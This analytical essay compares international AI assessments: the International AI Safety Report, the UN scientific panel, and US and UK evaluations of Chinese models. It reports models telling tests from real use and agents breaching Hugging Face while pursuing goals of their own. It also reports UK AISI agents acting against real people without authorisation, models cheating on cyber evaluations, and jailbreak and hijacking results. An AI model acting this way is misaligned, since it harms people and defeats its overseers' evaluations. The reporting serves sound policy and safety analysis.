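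Both groups review other people's published research, much of it from American companies and institutes. An official in Jakarta may find it easier to cite an international report than the American laboratory whose finding it repeats. The review doesn't make the original measurement more accurate, but the reviewers may have compared it with other evidence, and some of them may come from countries the official trusts.

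### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that more than 30 writers had full discretion over its content and that Bengio is ultimately responsible for it. It also concludes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers in any country could miss dangerous capabilities before a company releases a model.

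Governments take part in the International AI Safety Report through an Expert Advisory Panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, including Britain, China, India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, nominated representatives, as did the European Union, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The representatives read a draft and gave "technical feedback only", and the writers decided which suggestions to use. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, a single government delegation can delay the approval of a sentence.

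A government can nominate an adviser without accepting any particular finding. Bengio and his colleagues state that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. China's place on the list therefore shows that its government was willing to take part openly, which is a weaker sign of acceptance than citing a finding and much weaker than endorsing one.

The report's neutrality can be questioned because the British government commissioned it and owns the copyright. Of the 14 secretariat staff named in the 2026 edition, nine work at UK AISI and five at Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the secretariat at UK AISI provides operational support. UK AISI also tests models itself, so it is helping to run a review of its own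 field.

Participation in the writing was narrower than the list of nominating countries suggests. Nine of the writers work at American universities. One works at Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, and two of the senior advisers are at Tsinghua University. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the text, but DeepSeek and Alibaba are not among the companies listed.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) points out that Britain set the original procedures on its own and gave the chair full editorial control. Advisers could still dissent in writing. Ireland's representative did so in the interim version, objecting that its general tone was "excessively negative". A published dissent shows readers who disagreed and about what, which they can't learn from a text that delegates negotiated until nobody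 objected.

### The American refusal

The 2025 edition named the US Department of Commerce, but the 2026 edition does not list the United States among the nominating countries. Bengio confirmed that this was deliberate, saying the American government had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment, so the press account relies on the published list and on Bengio, who had little reason to invent a refusal that embarrassed his own report.

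Bengio's account leaves it unclear whether the Americans disliked the content or were avoiding international commitments in general. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January. The report's design is an unlikely explanation, because the chair was the same and governments still nominated advisers. But the American government had changed since Joe Biden's presidency, when most of the work on the 2025 edition took place. Bengio's team had also narrowed the 2026 edition to risks from the most advanced AI, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. If anything, this removed subjects likely to irritate the Trump administration.

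Later that month the United States endorsed a different text. At India's AI summit in Delhi, Michael Kratsios, head of the American delegation, said "We totally reject global governance of AI". According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, his government nevertheless signed the summit's main declaration, which dealt cautiously with risks such as misinformation and surveillance. It had refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit a year earlier. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, dismissed the Delhi text as "generic voluntary promises". If she is right, signing a vague declaration may commit a country to less than lending its name to a detailed scientific report.

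The clearest public support for the 2026 edition came from governments with an interest in its success. Ministers from Britain, which had commissioned it, and India, which was about to host its presentation, wrote forewords. The Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called for action on gaps in the evidence but linked safety to fair access to computing power and data. In China, the state-run newspaper China Daily quoted Bengio's remarks and noted that the report made no policy recommendations. Neither the forewords nor the coverage committed any government to act.

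### How governments designed the UN panel

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) established the panel, whose 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General runs an open call, considers nominations from governments and recommends candidates, whom the General Assembly appoints. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The panel must write one summary report a year, reviewing existing research on AI's opportunities and risks, and may add shorter briefs on particular themes.

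The resolution limits the panel to "the non-military domain", and negotiators made this limit stricter over successive drafts. The second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) mentioned the limit only in describing an earlier UN agreement. The third draft applied it to the resolution itself, and the fourth, in July 2025, also applied it to the panel's activities.

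The panel's restriction to civilian risks probably made it easier for military powers to accept, much as a narrow mandate had kept the Cold War seismologists meeting. But civilian and military risks are hard to separate in AI. A model that can break into a company's computers can also break into an enemy's, and the panel is allowed to assess only the civilian side of that danger.

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke writes that governments argued most about their own role in the panel. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He writes that the bloc wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel so they could give administrative guidance, and wanted them to have more say in nominating experts. Rich countries opposed any channel through which governments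 might influence the science. Because Oweke negotiated for the bloc, he may be inclined to present its demands as modest.

Developing countries had reason to want some control over the panel, since few of them have laboratories that could check its work. Rich countries could cite the IPCC as an argument against this, because governments there have removed inconvenient references from the summary. The rich countries largely prevailed. The resolution gives governments no part in drafting or approving reports, though they can question the co-chairs at the General Assembly up to twice a year. Governments also keep considerable power through the General Assembly, which may decide whether the panel continues when it reviews the panel in its 82nd session, opening in September 2027.

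Oweke adds that almost everyone agreed the panel should be independent of large technology companies, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for American ones. The limit of two members per nationality didn't prevent this. Desmarais's *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* identifies the two American members as a professor at the University of Minnesota and a retired professor from Colorado, so the four company employees apparently count towards other countries. Counts of IPCC authors by citizenship can mislead in the same way.

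Governments couldn't agree on detailed rules for the panel either. At the IPCC, a meeting of all member states decides how authors handle conflicts of interest, review drafts and settle disagreements. The resolution left these matters open, and Oweke concludes that the panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write the rules as well as apply them.

### The vote on the panel's members

The General Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United States could have demanded a vote on the AI resolution but let it pass. At the same meeting, American diplomats demanded a vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

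On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, though neither had objected when the Assembly created the panel six months earlier. Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states recorded no position.

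UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), a UN information centre's summary of the speeches, reports that the American representative registered a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted" and called it a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She told the UN to stop trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

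The panel has no power to regulate. It had not yet published a finding, so she can't have been rejecting its science. Her stated complaint was that the UN should not be assessing AI, and better evidence or more careful peer review would not answer that. Her reference to strategic competition suggests that American interests were part of the reason, since American companies lead the field and have the most to lose from international rules.

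China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and equipment) as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Iran's representative said the panel must hear developing countries and give them impartial scientific guidance. Both countries were asking for relevance and participation, and neither disputed the experts' competence.

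The British representative was more concerned with procedure. He said governments would use the reports widely only if they trusted the panel's independence and rigour. He therefore urged the members to agree on rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion, and to publish those rules.

 

Ukraine abstained because of the member Russia had nominated. Its representative supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about this expert, who he said had close links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated, but the resolution doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures, so other governments can't easily judge whether Ukraine was right.

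### The preliminary report

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its first findings on 1 July. It warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, and that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. It also found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

Five days later the panel's co-chairs presented the report in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting open to all 193 member states. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the reception. The European Union stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The United States had voted against the panel's members but still sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The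 co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

Before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others ranked safety first. Even a credible panel may therefore be warning many governments about a danger that isn't their main concern.

Reaction in China was favourable, at least among academics. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praises the panel's report for its attention to poorer countries and its recognition of Chinese open models. It also names the panel's two Chinese members, one of whom founded Alibaba's cloud business. This praise is weak evidence that Chinese officials would accept an unwelcome finding, because a report on America's dominance in computing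 power suits China.

Experts who met after the Geneva dialogue noted that the panel and the International AI Safety Report had identified many of the same risks. Bengio leads both efforts, and Bernhard Schölkopf, a German computer scientist, advised on the report and sits on the panel. Both also draw on much the same research, so their agreement adds little to the evidence from either one alone.

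In a United Nations press release, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy whose office coordinates the panel's secretariat, called the realities in the report "independently verified". That goes further than the evidence allows, because the panel reviews existing research, and a review can find that a claim is well supported without anyone having repeated the measurement.

### Disputes over the panel's independence

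A week after the panel published its preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not shown that it was independent of companies or governments. The panel had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth), but had not disclosed the amounts or conditions of their donations, or its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues say this isn't evidence that anyone has captured the panel. They want it to publish members' declarations of interest and set up a committee that can exclude members from topics where they have a conflict.

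The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential and has a committee review them. The case for publication is stronger for the AI panel than for the IPCC, because several of the AI panel's members work for companies whose products it assesses. The UN already requires the declarations, so publishing them would take little work.

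Tucker and colleagues also object to how the panel handled disagreement. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) presents "a broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. Readers can't tell which points members disagreed on or how many objected. A foreign ministry would learn a good deal from knowing whether a Chinese and an American member had both accepted a disputed claim about Chinese models.

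Their objection about evidence is harder to answer. The panel warned that developers carry out many of the safety tests on their own systems, but it still relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. It had little choice, because it had four months, its mandate was to use existing research, and companies hold much of the data. But it could have marked which claims depended on a company's own tests, so that readers could give less weight to the reassuring ones.

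Virginia Dignum, a co-author, served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism didn't come from people who opposed the idea. The panel does not appear to have replied to it directly. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a September press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, addresses one of the questions by stating that the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work and that the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". It does not address members' interests, the size of donations or the treatment of dissent.

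### How an American finding reached the UN

The September press release announced the panel's first thematic brief, on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The brief shows how a finding from one country can enter an international assessment.

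OpenAI held the records and disclosed the incident in July. It then engaged two American research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* stresses that METR's review was meant to be brief and to cover specific questions, and that METR had said so itself. All three organisations published reports in late August, and the UN panel's brief followed on 21 September.

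By then people were arguing about what the findings meant. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a dispute over a podcaster who had compared the agents' exchanges to "civilizations". Critics said the comparison distracted from OpenAI's responsibility and its poor security. The panel called neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson, but was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own.

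Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's reason for that worry. Systems that fail because they lack knowledge usually improve as they become more capable, but a system that pursues the wrong goal may do more harm because it gets better at reaching that goal. The panel put the Hugging Face incident in the second category. It said that stopping this incident was no assurance that people could control more capable agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of human control.

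The panel added interpretation and wider research but apparently made no new measurements of the incident. Its count of about 1,200 agents, for example, matches the one METR had published in August. A government that had already read METR's report should not treat the brief as a second observation, so if OpenAI's records were incomplete, the same gap would affect METR, Redwood and the UN.

The original evidence was unusually persuasive for a company's account because OpenAI was reporting a failure of its own systems. The brief made the finding easier for some governments to cite because it came from a UN body with Chinese and Russian members. But the panel released the brief as an advance unedited version, and Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

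UN Secretary-General António Guterres strongly supported the brief on the day it came out. On the same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. This principle is close to the panel's concern. The brief is unlikely to have caused the declaration, because diplomats usually negotiate such texts in advance. The declaration did not itself change any country's rules.

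Guterres returned to the subject on 23 November at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN hosted with Barbados. According to the Emirati state news agency WAM (2026), he called for comparable assessments, common terminology and more capacity for countries to test AI in their own conditions. WAM attributes none of these proposals to a government, so its report is not evidence that states accepted them.

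### Two reports or one

In August 2024, before the UN panel existed, Pouget and colleagues proposed a different arrangement. They argued that no single body could be fast, rigorous and politically acceptable at once. Involving many governments takes time and may weaken the text, while a small group of scientists can work quickly but may have little influence on ministers.

They therefore recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with governments deeply involved, as they are in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a narrower annual report on the most advanced AI, hosted permanently by the OECD, the International Science Council or a network of national AI institutes. The two groups would share some advisers and information but remain separate enough that politics didn't slow the scientists down.

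| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Writers work under the chair; governments nominate advisers | Secretary-General recommends 40 members; General Assembly appoints them |
| Money | Britain commissioned the report | Named donors include Germany, Japan and Spain |
| Secretariat | UK AISI and Mila | UN digital office, with staff from other UN agencies |
| Governments' role in the text | Nominees comment; writers decide | No approval |
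| Disagreement | Interim edition included an Irish dissent | "Broad consensus", with no account of who disagreed |
| United States | Backed the 2025 edition, declined in 2026 | Voted against the members |
| China | Nominated an adviser in 2026 | Voted for the members |

Two reports now exist, and their subjects differ roughly as Pouget and colleagues wanted. Bengio's team narrowed the 2026 edition of its report partly to complement the UN's broader work. But the UN chose the design that Pouget and colleagues had advised against, an annual report by independent scientists. The first UN draft, in March 2025, already called for one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), which had co-hosted the workshop behind the two-report proposal, accepted the annual schedule and suggested that working groups publish every six months.

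Pouget and colleagues feared that a scientist-led UN process would dilute the material on AI risks. So far the opposite complaint has been more prominent. Tucker and colleagues think the panel gives too much space to catastrophic risks and too little to the everyday harms of existing systems. The panel's design allowed it to publish on the Hugging Face incident within about two months of OpenAI's disclosure, whereas an IPCC-style cycle takes years.

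They also feared that a scientist-led UN panel would lose the political support that comes from involving governments. This is harder to judge. The 117 votes show wide support for the panel's members, but no government has had to approve any of its findings. Requiring government approval might have made the findings harder to disown, but it would also have given the United States, which objected to the panel's existence, a chance to block them.

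No government has yet clearly changed its policy because of either assessment. Both are new, and the IPCC took years to gain influence, so this doesn't show that their designs have failed. A better test will come when the panel reports a finding that is unwelcome to a government that voted for the panel, such as a serious danger in Chinese open models or a flaw in Europe's AI rules.

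## National AI evaluations and joint testing

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report run no tests of their own, so a government that doubts their figures has to consult whoever measured them. For Chinese models, that is often CAISI, which is part of the US Department of Commerce. The department promotes American exports, and the Chinese models CAISI tests compete with those exports. CAISI's results on these models therefore come from one country, and from an agency with an obvious stake in them.

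### The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, and four American models on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model won on almost every benchmark. One American model also cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

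The security tests showed larger gaps. CAISI ran the models as agents and tried to derail them with malicious instructions. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model followed those instructions 12 times as often as agents built on American frontier models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading claims made by the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American models.

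The Trump administration's AI Action Plan told CAISI to look for security flaws and malign influence in adversaries' AI systems. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, introduced the resulting work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The only foreign models CAISI had tested were Chinese, so it had no evidence about French or Emirati ones. Lutnick's comment would also have shown officials in other countries, such as Indonesia, that the evaluation's publisher wanted them to buy American models.

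None of this makes the 94% figure wrong. DeepSeek lets anyone download its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so a foreign laboratory can try the jailbreak itself. Lutnick's motives then matter much less. But the score for party narratives depends on which claims CAISI judged misleading, so a Chinese ministry could repeat the test exactly and still reject those judgments.

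One early critic was Eric Hartford, an American developer who releases open models with their refusals removed. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025), he argued that the government had presented ordinary weaknesses of open models as a security threat, without showing that DeepSeek had hidden anything malicious in its models. Hartford also has a stake, since he works with open models. He mostly objects to the conclusion Lutnick drew, and his argument does not refute the measurements.

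CAISI's next evaluation, published in December 2025, was more restrained. It reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, still trailed the leading American models but had beaten GPT-5 on one mathematics benchmark, 93.1% to 91.8%. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when it was tested in Chinese, but only about 7% in English. CAISI would have had reason to omit the English figure if it had wanted only to put off English-speaking customers.

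### The eight-month estimate

On 1 May 2026 CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model it had tested. V4 performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so CAISI estimated that V4 was that far behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked roughly equal to American models that were two months old.

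CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, and two of the nine were held-out.

| Benchmark | Field | Held-out | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Yes | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench | Software | Yes | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | No | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | No | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| FrontierScience | Science | No | 79% | 72% | 74% |
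| GPQA-Diamond | Science | No | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | No | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | No | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | No | 99% | 94% | 96% |

To combine these scores, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability, θ, and each task as an exam question with a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

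*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. CAISI reports ability on a scale where an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, these scores predict success rates of about 76% for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5. The lag is roughly the time between the best American and best Chinese models reaching the same ability.

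V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and lost badly on three, so how far behind it looks in a single ability score depends on how much each benchmark counts. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight. Abstract reasoning had only one benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, which therefore counts for a fifth of the total, three times as much as any of the mathematics contests. A Chinese engineer could reasonably object to giving a set of abstract puzzles as much weight as all of software engineering.

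The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, a technology news article, suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda and pointed out that CAISI's chart showed the gap between the two countries widening. An index from the company Artificial Analysis showed the gap holding fairly steady. Both could be accurate, since they use different tests and scales. But a government deciding which to believe would want to know why they differ, and CAISI's affiliation doesn't explain the difference.

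CAISI took precautions against bias. It says it chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, ran V4 on DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one science benchmark to check that it had set the model up properly. It also reported that V4 cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which reversed its finding about DeepSeek's costs the year before. That result could lose American companies customers, so it is better evidence of CAISI's honesty than results in their favour.

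### Why secret questions help and hurt

AI developers train their models on internet text, which often includes benchmark questions and their answers. Suppose a model can really solve half the problems on a 100-question test but has memorised the answers to 30 of them. It gets those 30 right and half of the other 70, for a score of 65%. If the testers keep the questions secret, it scores about 50%, which better predicts how it will do on new problems.

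V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 or 17 points on the two held-out benchmarks, but was level or ahead on most of the public science and mathematics tests. This somewhat resembles what one would expect if DeepSeek's training data had included the public answers. But V4 also trailed by 14 points on the cyber benchmark, which CAISI built from existing challenges on a university platform and does not class as held-out. V4 may instead be worse at unfamiliar puzzles and long tasks. The mathematics tests can't show much of a gap because all the models scored at least 90%.

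An outsider can't settle the matter without seeing the secret questions. PortBench asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. Its tasks might happen to suit the way American companies train their models, or its automatic marking might contain a mistake. Neither DeepSeek nor a third government could find out. CAISI has promised a fuller description of the benchmark, which would help but would not let anyone check how individual answers were marked.

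Keeping the test questions secret may also work unevenly. CAISI ran V4 on rented computers that DeepSeek didn't control, so DeepSeek never saw the questions. Testers normally reach closed American models through the developers' own servers, and those developers could keep a copy of the questions unless an agreement forbids it. Foreign testers can download V4 but not the American models, so they can repeat only half of the comparison.

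Testers can withhold some information and still be believed. A tester can publish a hash of the questions, a short code computed from the text, which would change if anyone altered a word. When the questions are too old to be useful, the tester releases them, and anyone can check that they match the code. A tester can also leave the questions with an outside custodian. The ARC-AGI-2 questions come from a private foundation, so one of CAISI's two held-out tests already has a source outside the government, though the foundation is American. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a paper in which Canada's AI institute recommends that evaluators disclose their aims and methods as fully as possible but withhold dangerous material, such as data on biological weapons.

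### Three estimates that measure different things

Two months after CAISI's estimate, the British government's UK AISI estimated a shorter lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October 2025, the American research group Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best models by only about three months on average.

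| | Which models | Which skills | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | Chinese against American | Five fields combined | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Leading open-weight against leading closed | Cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight against the best of any kind | General index, averaged over time | About 3 months |

These numbers are easy to confuse because the best open models of 2026 were Chinese, but Epoch's average also covers earlier periods when Meta, an American company, published some of the strongest open models. When Epoch compared the two countries directly, it found that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, which is close to CAISI's figure.

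UK AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each needing a particular hacking skill, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI warned against extending these results to other abilities, and said it had probably underestimated the open models slightly because it had not tuned its methods to them.

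UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, both tested V4. UK AISI found it five months behind the frontier on short cyber tasks. In the simulated attack, V4 did worse than a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier even when it was released. CAISI estimated an overall lag of eight months. Two allied governments can therefore test the same model competently and publish different numbers, and a foreign ministry that wanted to dismiss one result could cite the other.

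A lag measured in months also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Suppose the best Chinese model is 200 points behind and the American frontier is rising by 300 points a year. The lag is eight months. If the frontier speeds up to 600 points a year, the same 200 points amount to only four months, although the Chinese model is no closer in ability. Months are the right unit for a government that wants to know how long it has before a dangerous skill becomes freely available, but they are a poor measure of who is ahead.

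### The joint test of Kimi K3

In 2024, Britain and the United States jointly tested American models before their release, according to UK AISI's record of its work. In July 2026 they tested a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, and published the results within a week of its release. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the leading American models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's software into working attacks, Kimi K3 gained full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

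A second government's involvement adds less reassurance than it seems to, because the two institutes worked together and could have made the same mistakes. The choice of benchmark probably adds more. Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench and made it public, and Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights within days. Any government with enough computers could then repeat the tests on the Chinese model. The institutes called their results preliminary and acknowledged that they based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on this one benchmark.

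The comparison with American models matters in Washington, but a water company in Indonesia needs to know whether the model can break into its systems. The same assessment's findings on that are more worrying. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did nothing to stop it. The institutes concluded that, once inside, it could attack small and weakly defended networks on its own. A real network might be harder to attack, because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

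A Chinese model's low score can suit both China and the United States. In Hong Kong, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) presented the result as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese open models. An American official could use the same result to argue that American AI is better. When both sides can use a finding, neither has much reason to attack the test, so their silence is weak evidence that they trust it.

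### What Chinese officials have rejected

Chinese ministries have publicly rejected several American claims about AI, but these rejections were not responses to CAISI. The most prominent claim came on 8 September 2026, when three American agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese companies of distillation "at an industrial scale". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation.

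The next day China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), it also described distillation as a common practice that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. The two defences are consistent only if the dispute is really about whether distillation is wrong, which better evidence that it took place wouldn't resolve.

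The ministry had answered similar charges about Kimi K3 earlier in the summer. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, it accused the United States of ignoring the "extremely short interval" between Chinese and American releases, and said that some Chinese models already led the world. This is the closest the ministry came to disputing an eight-month lag, but it was talking about release dates, and a weaker model can come out on the same day as a stronger one.

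On 14 September, China's Foreign Ministry accused Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, of "fearmongering" and "malicious competition", Khaama Press reports. Amodei had said that China could overtake the United States in AI and had urged tighter limits on chip exports. Those limits would hurt Chinese companies, so the ministry had an obvious reason to object whatever it thought about the dangers of AI.

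The ministries did not mention CAISI, its scores or the joint test of Kimi K3 in any of these statements. At most, this is acceptance at the lowest level. Chinese officials may have thought the tests were fair, or they may have preferred not to publicise them. Their interests also conflict, since a lag makes Chinese models look less threatening to foreign governments but less attractive to foreign customers.

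### How chemical regulators accept each other's tests

Governments already rely on each other's laboratories to judge whether chemicals are safe. In the 1970s American inspectors discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, a large commercial laboratory, had faked many of its animal studies. The United States responded with rules on how laboratories must work, and other countries began to write their own. A company that wanted to sell a pesticide in ten countries might have had to repeat the same rat study for each one.

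In 1981 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, set up a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical using the agreed methods and working rules, every other member must accept the data. The methods are detailed enough to specify, for example, that a standard 90-day study of a chemical fed to rats needs at least three dose groups and an untreated group, each with at least ten males and ten females.

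The working rules, known as Good Laboratory Practice, are meant to expose fraud and carelessness. The laboratory writes a plan before the study begins, puts one named person in charge, and has staff who are not involved in the study check the work. It keeps the raw data so that an inspector can reconstruct what happened. Each government inspects the laboratories on its own territory, and teams from other countries regularly evaluate its inspections. A regulator that doubts a particular study can ask the laboratory's government to audit it.

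The system obliges governments to accept data but lets them draw their own conclusions. Two regulators can accept the same rat study and disagree about whether to ban the pesticide, because one worries more about farm workers and the other about food prices. This makes the system much easier to agree to than a deal on what is safe. The OECD estimated in 2019 that it saves about €309 million a year. Countries outside the OECD can join, as India, Brazil and South Africa have, though China has long stayed out.

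Compliance with Good Laboratory Practice shows that a laboratory did what it recorded, but not that it chose a good test. In 2009 John Peterson Myers and colleagues argued in *Environmental Health Perspectives* that regulators assessing bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, had relied on studies that followed the rules but used insensitive methods. They said the regulators had given too little weight to academic research that found harm. An approved AI test could likewise become outdated and still count as official proof of safety.

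#### Applying the model to AI

Governments have begun to develop a common protocol for testing AI models. Ten of them belong to a network of AI testing institutes that the UK coordinates. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 it published its first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). The guidance tells evaluators to mark every model's answers in the same way but lets them word the questions differently when they want to find out the most a model can do. This is sensible, but it could bias the results, because testers may be better at getting good performance out of models they know well.

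The guidance covers only automated tests of models, and mainly the use of existing tests. It leaves out deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards and does not cover tests of agents in detail. It therefore gives little help with jailbreaks, hijacked agents or simulated network attacks, the areas that produced the most worrying findings about Chinese models. It also builds on an American government document, and neither China nor India belongs to the network. The guidance could still spread. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources has published it for Australian evaluators as *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

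AI has no equivalent of the inspectors who visit chemical laboratories. UK AISI's disclosures of its own failures show why such inspectors would be useful. During a routine cyber test in 2026, its agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In July it also reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. An inspector could check whether a laboratory contains its agents, keeps complete records of what they do, and has someone read those records. A foreign government would then know that a model earned a high score through hacking skill and not by finding the answers.

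AI tests are easier to repeat than chemical safety tests. A rat study takes months, but a laboratory can put 50 requests to a model in an afternoon, and a sample that small is enough to expose a large exaggeration. Suppose an Indonesian laboratory wanted to check CAISI's claim that DeepSeek's model answered 94% of malicious requests. If the claim is correct, the laboratory should expect about 47 answers to 50 requests chosen at random from the same set. If the true rate were only 70%, it would get 43 or more answers less than 1% of the time.

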